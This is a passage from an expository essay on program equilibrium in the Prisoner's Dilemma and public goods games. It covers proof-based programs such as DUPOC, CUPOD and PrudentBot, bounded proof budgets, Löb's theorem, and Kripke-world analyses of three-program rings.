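PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that defect against DefectBot. OBot, from the collection of programs that Duclaux and colleagues studied, makes the opposite demand. It cooperates only if its opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot:

```
OBot(opponent):
    if opponent(CooperateBot) = C
       and opponent(DefectBot) = C:
        return C
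    else:
        return D
```

OBot, CooperateBot and DUPOC form a strict open triple with CooperateBot in the middle:

- OBot and CooperateBot cooperate. CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, so it passes both parts of OBot's test.
- CooperateBot and DUPOC cooperate, because DUPOC can prove that CooperateBot will.
- OBot and DUPOC defect against each other. DUPOC cooperates with CooperateBot but not with DefectBot, so OBot defects. DUPOC then has no proof that OBot cooperates, and it defects too.

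Duclaux and colleagues proved all three outcomes for every sufficiently large proof budget and checked the proofs by computer, so this triple, unlike the one with PrudentBot, does not depend on unlimited proofs. CooperateBot, which PrudentBot was built to exploit, scores highest in this group with 6, while the other two programs earn 4 each.

OBot's rule is hard to defend as a strategy because it rewards opponents for letting DefectBot exploit them. OBot also fails its own test. DefectBot always defects, so OBot defects against it, and two OBots therefore defect against each other.

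Still, the rule shows that two tests for cooperation can be incompatible. PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that defect against DefectBot, while OBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with DefectBot. No program can do both, so no program can achieve mutual cooperation with both PrudentBot and OBot.

### Programs that single out one opponent

Some programs refuse a particular opponent by name. Duclaux and colleagues call theirs trolls. One of them, DupocTrollBot, cooperates with everyone except DUPOC:

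```
DupocTrollBot(k)(opponent):
    if some proof of length at most k shows
       that the opponent is exactly DUPOC(k):
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

TitForTatBot cooperates with DupocTrollBot because DupocTrollBot cooperates with CooperateBot. DupocTrollBot also cooperates with TitForTatBot, because TitForTatBot is not DUPOC. TitForTatBot and DUPOC cooperate with each other, as before. But DupocTrollBot recognises DUPOC and defects, and DUPOC defects because it finds no proof of cooperation. This is another strict open triple, with TitForTatBot in the middle. Duclaux and colleagues have also checked it by computer.

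TitForTatBot cannot detect the problem, because it looks only at how its opponents treat CooperateBot, and both DupocTrollBot and DUPOC treat CooperateBot well.

DupocTrollBot gets a payoff of 1 by refusing to cooperate with DUPOC, when it could have had 3 by cooperating. The refusal is also easy to evade, because DupocTrollBot checks for one exact text and would not recognize a DUPOC with a renamed variable.

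A program can also give one named program special importance without automatically defecting against any program. JustBot, an example from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates with any opponent that provably cooperates with DUPOC. A program that cooperates only with that exact copy of DUPOC can exploit JustBot, which cooperates with it and gets 0. DUPOC cooperates with both programs, so the three form an open triple of the looser kind, in which JustBot earns 3 in total, DUPOC earns 6 and the exploiter earns 7.

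### Why no program is compatible with all others

DUPOC is not the only program that someone can single out. For any program P, there is a program that refuses P and nobody else:

```
RefuseP(opponent):
    if opponent's text = P's text:
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

RefuseP cooperates with every program except P, so P and RefuseP never cooperate with each other, whatever cooperation test P uses. DefectBot also shows that no program can achieve mutual cooperation with every opponent, but RefuseP is a more informative example because DefectBot never cooperates at all. Rewriting P to get around the refusal doesn't solve the problem, because someone can write a new refuser for the new version. Barasz and colleagues use the same construction to show that no program earns the highest possible payoff against every opponent.

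A program can refuse to cooperate with another because of its behaviour instead of its text. Barasz and colleagues study "modal agents", programs that act only on what they can prove about how the opponent treats them and certain simpler programs. DUPOC and PrudentBot are both modal agents. If two modal agents act differently against some third one, then some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. A program can therefore base its decision to cooperate on almost any difference in how others behave.

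Barasz and colleagues suggest that PrudentBot is good enough for the opponents we should expect it to meet in practice. These are programs that ignore their opponents, like CooperateBot and DefectBot, and programs that respond to predictions of what their opponents will do, like DUPOC. They do not expect programs like JustBot to arise naturally.

That is plausible for programs such as RefuseP and DupocTrollBot, whose refusals lower their own payoffs and bring them no benefit. It is less plausible for TitForTatBot, whose rule is short and easy to justify. The organiser of the 2013 tournament used TitForTatBot as the sample entry when announcing the rules.

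Incompatibility can also arise without a program that punishes anyone. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of programs called WaitFairBot, one for each number K. PA+K is PA with K axioms added one at a time, each stating that the system so far is consistent. The WaitFairBot for K cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates.

We have every reason to think that PA+K is consistent, so in practice WaitFairBot behaves much like DUPOC. But to prove that WaitFairBot cooperates, an opponent must first prove that PA+K is consistent, which is impossible within PA+K itself. The ordinary DUPOC searches for proofs in PA, so it never finds one, and the two programs defect against each other.

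A DUPOC that searches in PA+(K+1) would cooperate with WaitFairBot, but no single proof system is enough for every K. Barasz and colleagues state that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to cooperate with WaitFairBot once K is large enough.

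## When a proof search runs out

WaitFairBot and the ordinary DUPOC defect against each other because DUPOC cannot prove something that is true. That example relies on carefully chosen axioms, but a limited proof budget can cause the same kind of failure with ordinary programs. With a budget of 10 characters, DUPOC defects even against CooperateBot, because no proof that CooperateBot cooperates is that short.

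For facts as simple as this, Critch and colleagues expect a billion characters to be enough in any reasonable proof language. But the programs in their paper try every string in alphabetical order, using an alphabet of 100 characters, so each extra character of budget makes a full search about 100 times longer. A better search order can find an existing proof much sooner. It helps less when there is no proof, because the program must then rule out every possible proof within its budget. Programmers therefore have a reason to keep budgets small, and they may not all choose the same size.

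### A long program and a small budget

Suppose three players submit versions of DUPOC that differ only in length and proof budget, both measured in characters:

| Program | Length | Proof budget |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| B | 1,000 | 10,000,000 |
| C | 50,000 | 10,000,000 |

The numbers are only illustrative. Suppose also that the argument from Löb's theorem works whenever both budgets are at least ten times the length of the longer program.

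- A and B cooperate, because even A's budget is ten times the length of either program.
- B and C cooperate, because both budgets are 200 times the length of C.
- A and C defect against each other. A searches for a proof of the sentence "C cooperates with A". This sentence has to specify C, which takes about 50,000 characters, and a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves. A therefore finds nothing and defects. C has plenty of budget left, but since A really does defect, a sound proof system contains no proof that A cooperates. So C defects too.

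This is a strict open triple with totals of 4, 6 and 4. Abbreviations don't help A, because a proof must still contain C's code once to define the abbreviation. A could delete comments from C's code before searching, but that fails if C's working code is itself too long.

The incentive to write clear code, which Critch and colleagues count in DUPOC's favour, does not help here. C's code may be perfectly clear, and B verifies it easily, but C still loses 2 points because of A's budget.

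### Budgets that grow with the opponent's length

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives programs a larger budget for longer opponents:

```
DUPOC(k, G)(opponent):
    budget = k + G(length of opponent)
    if some proof of length at most budget shows
       that opponent(DUPOC(k, G)) = C:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

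Here G is an increasing function, and G = 0 gives the ordinary DUPOC. More generally, Critch calls a program *G-fair* if the proof system can prove that the program cooperates whenever a proof of length at most k + G(length of opponent) shows that the opponent cooperates with the program. CooperateBot is trivially G-fair, but PrudentBot is not, because it defects against CooperateBot, whose cooperation is easy to prove.

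Critch's theorem says:

> For any two G-fair programs there is a threshold r such that they cooperate with each other whenever both of their values of k are above r.

Its three conditions involve a function E, where E(n) is the length of proof the system needs to confirm that a given proof of length n exists.

1. For every constant c, E(c log k) grows more slowly than k.
2. Some function f(k) grows faster than every E(c log k) but more slowly than k.
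3. For every length ℓ, G(ℓ) is greater than 6f(2^ℓ).

The 2^ℓ appears because a program's code contains its own k, which takes at least log₂ k characters to write. A program of length ℓ therefore has a k of at most 2^ℓ, so condition 3 makes G(ℓ) greater than 6f(k).

Critch expects E to be linear in practical proof systems, because checking a proof takes time proportional to its length. If E is linear, G(ℓ) = 7ℓ log₂ ℓ grows fast enough. In the example, this would add about 5.5 million characters to A's budget for C, and A and C would cooperate. For their own proof system, Duclaux and colleagues proved only that E grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. That bound is enough for condition 1. To be sure of satisfying the other two, G would have to grow faster than ℓ^16, which for C is more than 10^75 characters, though the true requirement may be far lower.

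The theorem rules out open triples among G-fair programs, provided that each k is above the thresholds for all the pairs. Nobody knows how high those thresholds are. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists this as an open problem, even for two copies of DUPOC, and asks whether the threshold grows polynomially with the length of the programs. Levine writes that explicit bounds would give a value of k that is large enough, where the current argument shows only that one exists.

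G-fairness also lets opponents control how long a program searches. If a defector pads its code to 50,000 characters, A has to exhaust a budget of about 5.5 million characters before it stops searching.

### DUPOC against CUPOD

CUPOD never defects against a cooperator, so it always behaves as G-fairness requires. But G-fairness also requires the proof system to prove this. For CUPOD, the system would have to prove that it never contains both a proof that the opponent cooperates and a proof that the opponent defects. Proving this for every budget would amount to proving its own consistency, so Critch's theorem does not apply to CUPOD.

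In 2022 Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates. The obvious argument for this is that the two programs are mirror images, so they should take opposite actions, and DUPOC never cooperates with a defector. They noted that this argument is incomplete because swapping C and D in the programs does not swap them inside the proof checker. If the proof system writes C as 0 and D as 1, for example, a fact about cooperation may have a shorter proof than the corresponding fact about defection.

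In 2026 Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by constructing a proof system that treats the two actions alike. It consists of Peano Arithmetic and an axiom saying that one of the symbols C and D stands for 0 and the other for 1, without saying which. The argument, which they call transposition, then runs as follows:

1. Take any proof and swap C and D throughout. The result is a valid proof of the swapped sentence. The rules of logic and the axioms of arithmetic don't mention C or D, and the system includes the extra axiom in both orders. The new proof has the same length as the old one, because length is the number of symbols.
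2. Swap C and D throughout a program, including in the sentence it tries to prove. By step 1, the new program's search succeeds exactly when the old one's did, provided that its opponent has been swapped too. So swapping both programs in a match swaps both actions.
3. Swapping C and D turns DUPOC into CUPOD and CUPOD into DUPOC. The new match is the same as the old one, with the players in each other's seats. By step 2, CUPOD therefore does the opposite of what DUPOC does.
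4. So one of them cooperates and the other defects. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

Step 2 needs some care because sentences of arithmetic refer to programs by code numbers, and swapping C and D doesn't change a number. Duclaux and colleagues therefore give DUPOC and CUPOD the same code number and use the order of the symbols C and D to show which one is meant. Swapping the symbols then turns one program's name into the other's.

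The result holds whenever both programs have the same budget, whatever its size. It applies to this proof system, and the argument does not carry over to systems that treat C and D differently.

Both programs cooperate with CooperateBot if the budget is large enough, so the three form an open triple:

| Program | Against DUPOC | Against CooperateBot | Against CUPOD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
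| DUPOC | – | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| CooperateBot | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| CUPOD | 0 | 3 | – | 3 |

CooperateBot and CUPOD both cooperate with DUPOC, but DUPOC can verify only CooperateBot's cooperation, so it defects against CUPOD. The player who submitted CUPOD could raise their total from 3 to 6 by switching to DUPOC, or even to CooperateBot. Either switch would lower the total of the player who submitted DUPOC from 7 to 6.

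### Why a failed search is hard to verify

CUPOD cooperates with DUPOC only because it searches for a proof that DUPOC defects and finds none. To prove that CUPOD cooperates, DUPOC would have to prove that this search fails.

A successful search is easy to verify, because anyone can check the proof that it found. To verify a failed search, one has to show that none of the possible strings is a proof. Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that this can take more than the budget of the search itself:

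```
AntiBot(k)(opponent):
    if some proof of length at most k shows
       that AntiBot(k) defects against its own copy:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

When AntiBot plays a copy of itself, it searches for a proof of length k or less that the copy defects. If it found one, both programs would cooperate, so the proof's conclusion would be false. A sound proof system contains no such proof, so the search fails and both programs defect, yet no proof of length k or less shows that they do. So when a search with budget k fails, there isn't always a proof of length k or less that shows what the program does as a result.

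This affects programs that are much friendlier than AntiBot. CupodTrollBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent is exactly CUPOD. It finds no such proof against DUPOC, so it cooperates. But to verify this, DUPOC must prove that CupodTrollBot's search fails, and it is an open question whether DUPOC can do so within its budget. If it can't, DUPOC exploits CupodTrollBot. CupodTrollBot's programmer could avoid the problem by having it compare the opponent's text directly with CUPOD's. DUPOC could then follow the comparison step by step, without proving that a search fails.

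### The bounded consistency problem

An inconsistent proof system can prove any statement, including that DUPOC is CUPOD. So to show that CupodTrollBot finds no proof of this within k characters, DUPOC would in effect have to show that no proof of about that length ends in a contradiction. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof of length at most n ends in a contradiction. The system can prove Con(n) for any particular n by checking every string up to that length, but such a proof is enormous. Duclaux and colleagues show that several of their open matches depend on whether Con(n) has a proof only about n characters long, a question they call the bounded consistency problem.

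*Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) reviews what logicians know about the length of such proofs. In 1979 Harvey Friedman proved that the shortest one has length at least n^ε for some ε above 0. His proof uses a self-referential sentence that is true exactly when it has no proof of length n or less, much like the statement that AntiBot defects. Pudlák later proved that Peano Arithmetic has proofs of Con(n) whose length is at most polynomial in n. For some other systems the bounds are closer, with a lower bound of roughly n/log² n and an upper bound of a constant multiple of n. But even a factor of two matters if the proof has to fit into a budget of n.

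A larger budget can solve the problem for only one of the two programs, because they cannot each have a larger budget than the other. If DUPOC's budget is exponentially larger than CUPOD's, DUPOC can go through every string that CUPOD tries, confirm that none is a proof, and cooperate.

The problem is probably worse when the opponent searches in a stronger proof system. Pudlák conjectures that for every proof system there is another whose bounded consistency the first cannot prove in polynomial length. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) points out that a proof in the weaker system would then only rule out contradictions much shorter than the proof itself. A program that uses the weaker system might therefore need a budget that grows faster than any polynomial in its opponent's budget. Proving the conjecture must be very hard, because it implies that P ≠ NP, which is a famous open problem.

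### PrudentBot with a limited budget

Whenever PrudentBot checks how a DUPOC treats DefectBot, it has to verify that a proof search failed, because a DUPOC defects against DefectBot only when it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. With unlimited proofs, PrudentBot runs this check in the stronger system PA+1.

In 2014 Barasz and colleagues expected all their theorems to hold for bounded programs with the right parameters. Critch and colleagues were less sure and asked in 2022 whether a bounded PrudentBot exists. Duclaux and colleagues have since written one, which runs both checks in the same proof system with the same budget k. Its cooperation with DUPOC depends on whether the required proof fits within k. So does its cooperation with its own copy, because the copy, like DUPOC, defects against DefectBot only when a search fails.

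For large k, the outcomes are as follows:

| Match | If the proofs do not fit within k | If they fit within k |
|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot and DUPOC | both defect | both cooperate |
| PrudentBot and its own copy | both defect | both cooperate |
| PrudentBot and TitForTatBot | both defect | both defect |
| DUPOC and TitForTatBot | both cooperate | both cooperate |

If the proofs don't fit within the limit, PrudentBot achieves mutual cooperation with none of the 14 programs that Duclaux and colleagues paired it with, including itself. Since it has no partners, it cannot be part of an open triple. If the proofs do fit, PrudentBot, DUPOC and TitForTatBot form the same open triple as with unlimited proofs. PrudentBot's total then rises from 2 to 4 and DUPOC's from 4 to 6, while TitForTatBot gets 4 either way.

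Programmers may be able to avoid this question by having a bounded PrudentBot run its second check in a stronger system, as the original does. Pudlák notes that if one system proves another consistent, it can prove Con(n) for the other in a length proportional to the number of digits in n. The proof that DUPOC defects against DefectBot would then easily fit within a large k, and by the argument from Löb's theorem, PrudentBot should cooperate with DUPOC and with its own copy. TitForTatBot would still defect against PrudentBot, so this repair would also bring back the open triple.

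## Three programs in a ring: self-fulfilling trust and self-fulfilling suspicion

CUPOD cooperates with DUPOC because its proof search fails. DUPOC cannot verify that failure, so it defects. In a larger group, the same problem can affect programs that never check CUPOD. The simplest case is a ring of three programs in group play. Each program outputs a single action based on only one of the others: A checks B, B checks C, and C checks A.

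Pairwise results do not reliably predict what happens in such a ring. Two DUPOCs cooperate as a pair, but both defect if the third program is a CUPOD. Two CUPODs defect as a pair, but both cooperate if the third program is a DUPOC.

### Working out the outcome world by world

Barasz and colleagues translate programs into provability logic, in which □X means "Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves X". If A watches B, the two programs become

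```
DUPOC:  A cooperates  ↔  □(B cooperates)
CUPOD:  A cooperates  ↔  not □(B defects)
```

where ↔ means "exactly when". A ring gives three such formulas, each of which refers to the next program. This is circular, but theorems of provability logic guarantee exactly one solution as long as every mention of another program's action is inside a □.

To find the solution, one fills in a small table. Its rows are "worlds", numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and there is one rule:

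> □X is true in a world exactly when X is true in every earlier world.

World 0 has no earlier worlds, so every □ statement is true there. This determines the three actions in world 0, which determine those in world 1, and so on. In the rings below, once two consecutive worlds have the same actions, all later worlds have them too, and these are the actions the programs actually take.

The forum post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* compares worlds to the rows of a truth table. Each world stands for a different assumption about how far we can trust PA. In world 0, PA is inconsistent and proves everything. In world 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, and each later world adds another level of consistency. The late worlds give the real outcome because we have every reason to think that all these systems are consistent. But PA cannot rule out the early worlds, so it proves a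 statement of this kind only if the statement is true in every world.

Another post, *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, explains why the actions always settle. A □ statement can change only once, from true to false, because a single exception in an earlier world makes it false from then on. The post also defines such programs for games with any number of players. Barasz and colleagues studied only two-player games and listed games with more players as an open problem.

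The outcomes of the four rings below are worked out here by this published method, and they assume unlimited proof searches.

### Three DUPOCs and three CUPODs

Three DUPOCs all cooperate:

| World | A (DUPOC) | B (DUPOC) | C (DUPOC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |

In world 0 every search succeeds, so every program cooperates. In world 1 the result of each search depends only on world 0, where every program cooperates, so every program cooperates again. Löb's theorem gives the same result. If there were a proof that all three cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so such a proof exists.

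Three CUPODs all defect:

| World | A (CUPOD) | B (CUPOD) | C (CUPOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | defects | defects | defects |
| 1 | defects | defects | defects |

CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects, yet three CUPODs in a ring all defect. If there were a proof that all three defect, each would find it and defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so their suspicion is self-fulfilling, as the DUPOCs' trust was.

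Critch and colleagues proved the two-program version of this result, in which a CUPOD meets its own copy and both defect for every sufficiently large proof budget. A fairly short proof of defection exists because the proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. As with two DUPOCs, this self-reference avoids an endless regress, which here would make the search run out and leave both programs cooperating by default.

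With a small enough budget, the search ends without finding a proof, and CUPOD cooperates with its copy. In the proof system of Duclaux and colleagues, transposition implies that, at any given budget, two CUPODs defect exactly when two DUPOCs cooperate. Two CUPODs therefore stop cooperating once the budget is large enough for two DUPOCs to cooperate.

### One CUPOD among DUPOCs

Now replace one of the three DUPOCs with a CUPOD:

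| World | A (DUPOC) | B (DUPOC) | C (CUPOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| 1 | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| 2 | defects | defects | cooperates |
| 3 | defects | defects | cooperates |

Only C, the CUPOD, cooperates. B checks C and defects, because C's cooperation is true in every world except world 0, and that one exception makes it unprovable. A checks B, which actually does defect, so A defects too. A never checks C, and A and B would have cooperated as a pair.

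C checks A but does not detect that A defects. A's defection also results from a failed search, and the statement "A defects" is false in worlds 0 and 1. So C cooperates with two programs that defect.

The cause is the same at every point in the ring. PA cannot prove that a search in PA fails, because that would prove PA's own consistency. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* has to assume consistency even to show that a fair program defects against DefectBot, which its author describes in the comments as a surprise.

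### One DUPOC among CUPODs

With two CUPODs and one DUPOC, the table takes slightly longer to settle:

| World | A (DUPOC) | B (CUPOD) | C (CUPOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | defects | defects |
| 1 | defects | defects | cooperates |
| 2 | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| 3 | defects | cooperates | cooperates |

Both CUPODs (B and C) cooperate, and the DUPOC (A) defects. C cannot prove that A defects, so C cooperates. Since C cooperates, B finds no proof that C defects, and B cooperates too. A cannot prove that B cooperates, because B's cooperation depends on its proof search failing, so A defects.

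In the two rings with only one kind of program, every search succeeds. In the two mixed rings, and in mixed rings of any length, every search fails and each program takes its default action. Every mixed ring has a DUPOC that watches a CUPOD. The CUPOD defects in world 0, so the DUPOC defects from world 1 on. If another DUPOC watches that one, it defects from world 2 on, and so on back to the nearest CUPOD. The same argument with the actions reversed shows that every CUPOD ends up cooperating. A mixed ring of two is DUPOC against CUPOD, and the method gives the outcome that Duclaux and colleagues proved for limited budgets.

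### Institutions that open their books

Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions could behave like these programs. Suppose two institutions each have a policy of cooperating once it knows the other will. They inspect each other's rules, culture and staff, and then sign a "cooperative affidavit". This is a prediction that both will cooperate, not a contract, and nothing enforces it. Each can see that the prediction gives the other a reason to cooperate, so it comes true.

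Other institutions may cooperate mainly because they do not understand each other well enough to predict defection. If they become transparent, they may start to expect defection, and this expectation can also be self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions to consider replacing CUPOD-like policies with DUPOC-like ones before revealing their inner workings.

This application is a conjecture. The theorems require reasoners that can represent their own reasoning and the resources it uses, and it is unclear how closely an institution fits that description. Self-fulfilling expectations are also hard to identify in practice. Critch and colleagues cite economists who explain currency crises this way, but also quote Paul Krugman's warning that self-fulfilling crises are very difficult to distinguish from inevitable ones.

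The rings show what the advice would do in a group of three. Suppose that each program's single action counts against both of the others, with the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs:

| Ring | Programs that cooperate | Each DUPOC gets | Each CUPOD gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three CUPODs | 0 | – | 2 |
| One DUPOC, two CUPODs | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Two DUPOCs, one CUPOD | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Three DUPOCs | 3 | 6 | – |

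A player choosing between the two programs always earns more with DUPOC: 8 instead of 2 alongside two CUPODs, 5 instead of 3 alongside one of each, and 6 instead of 0 alongside two DUPOCs. So each institution gains by following the advice, whatever the others do.

Not every switch helps the group, though. When a second player switches to DUPOC, the number of cooperators falls from two to one. The first player to switch drops from 8 to 5, and the last CUPOD drops from 3 to 0. Only the third switch brings everyone to 6.

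Three DUPOCs are also in program equilibrium. If one player switches to a program that defects, the DUPOC that watches it finds no proof of cooperation and defects, and the third program, which watches that DUPOC, defects for the same reason. The player who switched then gets 2 instead of 6.

### Giving the watcher a stronger proof system

In the ring with two DUPOCs and one CUPOD, the CUPOD's player could fix the problem by switching to DUPOC. B's player could also fix it, by having B search for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA. B may then assume that PA is consistent, so it can ignore world 0, the only world in which C defects:

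| World | A (DUPOC in PA) | B (DUPOC in PA+1) | C (CUPOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| 2 | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |

Now all three programs cooperate. A can keep using PA, because B's cooperation results from a successful search and A only has to confirm that B finds its proof. B's payoff rises from 5 to 6, and B remains safe from exploitation as long as PA+1 proves only true statements.

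In the ring with one DUPOC and two CUPODs, all three programs would cooperate if A searched in PA+2. PA+1 is not enough, because B starts cooperating only in world 2, so A has to ignore worlds 0 and 1. But A's player has no reason to switch to PA+2, because A would then get 6 instead of 8. Switching to PA+1 in a pair also lowers the player's score, because a DUPOC that searches in PA+1 cooperates with CUPOD and gets 3, while an ordinary DUPOC exploits CUPOD and gets 4.

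### Commitments that respond directly to actions

A player could avoid proofs and make a commitment about the other players' actions, such as "I cooperate if you do". Stated this way, DUPOC and CUPOD are the same commitment, because "defect unless the next program cooperates" and "cooperate unless the next program defects" both mean "do what the next program does".

In a ring of three, that commitment is consistent with either everyone cooperating or everyone defecting, and it does not determine which happens. When the programs use proof searches, the outcome depends on the default action, and in a mixed ring it is neither of these two.

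Other commitments have no consistent outcome at all. Suppose that

- A cooperates if B cooperates,
- B cooperates if C cooperates, and
- C cooperates if A does *not* cooperate.

If A cooperates, then C defects, so B defects, so A defects. If A defects, then C cooperates, so B cooperates, so A cooperates. Either way there is a contradiction. Barasz and colleagues prefer programs that act on proofs partly because commitments of this kind often have several consistent outcomes or none.

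The version with proofs always has exactly one outcome. Let A and B be DUPOCs, and let C cooperate if it proves that A defects:

| World | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| 2 | cooperates | defects | defects |
| 3 | defects | defects | defects |
| 4 | defects | defects | defects |

All three programs defect. There is no contradiction, because C responds only to a proof in PA that A defects, and no such proof exists.

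"C cooperates if A does not" could also mean that C cooperates *unless it proves that A cooperates*. Under this reading, A and B still defect, but C cooperates because it finds no proof that A cooperates. So the original commitment has two natural translations into programs, and C acts differently in each.

Arbital's *Modal combat*, an online introduction to the subject, works through a match between this second version of C and a DUPOC. It derives a correct formula for when C cooperates but wrongly calls the formula false. The formula is equivalent to the statement that PA+1 is consistent, so C cooperates, while the DUPOC defects.

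### Penalties for contradictory commitments

Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, keep commitments about actions and add a rule for when those commitments do not determine an outcome. A conditional strategy specifies a player's action for every combination of the others' actions. If the players' strategies have no consistent outcome, or have several but none that is best or tied for best for every player, the result is a "disagreement" and everyone receives the worst payoff in the game.

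With the payoffs used for the rings, that is 0, so the three players with the contradictory commitments would get 0 each, while the proof-based version in which everyone defects gives them 2 each. Three players who each do what the next one does, however, would not disagree. They all prefer the outcome in which everyone cooperates, so that outcome counts.

Bastianello and Ismail prove that with this penalty every three-person game has an equilibrium that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Their proof starts from a Pareto-optimal outcome that gives one player the highest payoff that player can get anywhere in the game. In the three-person Prisoner's Dilemma, A gets this payoff by defecting while B and C cooperate. The proof's strategies then look like this:

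- A defects if B and C act alike, and cooperates if they act differently.
- B cooperates unless A cooperates and C defects.
- C cooperates unless A cooperates and B defects.

The only consistent outcome is that A defects and the others cooperate, which gives A 8 points and the others 3 each. If B switches to defecting unconditionally, A cooperates exactly when C does, but C cooperates exactly when A defects. These commitments contradict each other, so B gets 0 instead of 3. The same kind of contradiction that left the earlier commitments without an outcome deters B from defecting here.

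The players can avoid such an unequal outcome if each of them cooperates exactly when both others do. Everyone then cooperates and gets 6. This is also an equilibrium, and it does not depend on the penalty, because no player can cause a disagreement by changing only their own strategy.

The unequal equilibrium depends on how harsh the penalty is. Bastianello and Ismail also consider a milder rule. Under it, if there is no consistent outcome, each player gets their average payoff over all outcomes in which at least one player's action fits that player's own strategy. B would then switch to defecting unconditionally, which would raise B's payoff from 3 to about 4.6. The three players with the contradictory commitments would get 4 each, twice what they would get if everyone defected. For this milder rule, Bastianello and Ismail prove that an equilibrium without randomization exists only in the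 case of two players.

With four or more players, the harsh penalty deters so much that every outcome of the game can be an equilibrium, even one in which a single player cooperates and all the others defect. That player gets 0 and would gain by defecting if the others did not respond, but the others can choose strategies that turn any change into a disagreement.

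## How one incompatible pair can stop a whole group

When the three programs with partner lists played in pairs, the incompatibility between A and C did not lower B's payoff. In group play, where each program takes only one action, it can lower B's payoff as much as theirs.

Take a public goods game with three players. Each player has one unit, which their program either contributes to a common pool or withholds. The game multiplies the pool by 1.8 and divides it equally among all three players, including those who withheld. Each contributed unit therefore pays 0.6 to every player:

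| Number of contributors | Each contributor gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | – |

A player gains 0.4 by withholding, whatever the others do. But each player earns 1.8 if all contribute and only 1 if nobody does, so this is a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma.

Suppose the players submit programs of the following kind, where m is a number that each programmer chooses:

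```
Contributor(m)(others):
    if some proof shows that at least m programs
       on my list contribute:
        contribute
    else:
        withhold
```

B's list contains A and C, while A and C each list only B.

If m = 2 for all three, each program contributes only if both of the others are acceptable to it and contribute. A has only one program on its list, so it cannot have two acceptable contributors, and it withholds. C withholds for the same reason. B accepts both A and C, but neither contributes, so B withholds too. All three players earn 1.

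If m = 1, each program needs only one acceptable contributor. B meets that requirement for A and C, and either of them meets it for B. All three contribute and earn 1.8, although A and C still reject each other.

### What A and B should do if C holds out

When every program has m = 1, C's player can earn even more if C withholds. A and B still contribute because each has the other on its list, so they earn 1.2 each and C earns 2.2. C's player can get the same result without submitting a defector by setting C's m to 2, since C rejects A and would then withhold.

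A's player has the same option. If B requires one acceptable contributor, the payoffs to A, B and C are:

| | C requires one | C requires two |
|---|---|---|
| **A requires one** | 1.8, 1.8, 1.8 | 1.2, 1.2, 2.2 |
| **A requires two** | 2.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 1, 1, 1 |

A's and C's players are in a game of Chicken, where each does best by holding out alone and both do worst if both hold out. If C is going to hold out, A's player should still let A contribute, because 1.2 is better than 1. But that gives C's player a reason to hold out.

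B's player can remove this reason by requiring two contributors while A and C require one. All three programs then contribute. If C's player switches to a program that withholds, B withholds as well. That leaves A with no contributor on its list, so A withholds too, and C's player earns 1 instead of 1.8. The same happens if A's or B's player switches. The three programs therefore form a program equilibrium in which everyone contributes despite the incompatible pair.

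So a strict requirement deters free-riding without doing harm in B, which accepts everyone, but in A or C it makes the whole group impossible to satisfy.

B's strictness helps only if it influences the other players. If C withholds anyway, A and B each earn 1 instead of 1.2. A player who expects C's programmer to ignore B's code should let B contribute even if only A does.

### The largest self-supporting set

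The same reasoning works for groups of any size and for many other conditions. The theorem in this part is original and extends the argument Barasz and colleagues gave for two DUPOCs.

Suppose each program contributes exactly when it can prove that some condition on the others' contributions holds. The condition must be *monotone*, meaning that if it holds for a set of contributors, it still holds when more programs join that set. "At least two programs on my list contribute" and "B contributes, and so does A or C" are both monotone. "A does not contribute" and "exactly one other program contributes" are not monotone.

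People make monotone commitments too. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) gives the example of US states that pledge to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same. A state bound by this pledge stays bound when more states join.

A set of programs is *self-supporting* if every member's condition holds when all the members contribute and nobody else does. If two sets are self-supporting, their union is too, because each member's condition already held in its own set and extra contributors cannot make it fail. The union of all self-supporting sets is therefore the largest self-supporting set, M.

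> The programs that contribute are exactly the members of M.

Löb's theorem shows that every member of M contributes. Let P be the statement "every member of M contributes".

1. Suppose the proof system proves P.
2. Each member's condition holds if the members of M contribute, and because it is monotone, it holds whether or not anyone else contributes. The system can check this from the code, so it also proves that each member's condition holds.
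3. Each member finds this proof and contributes. So P is true.
4. The system can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, so it proves "if P is provable, then P". By Löb's theorem it proves P, and every member of M contributes.

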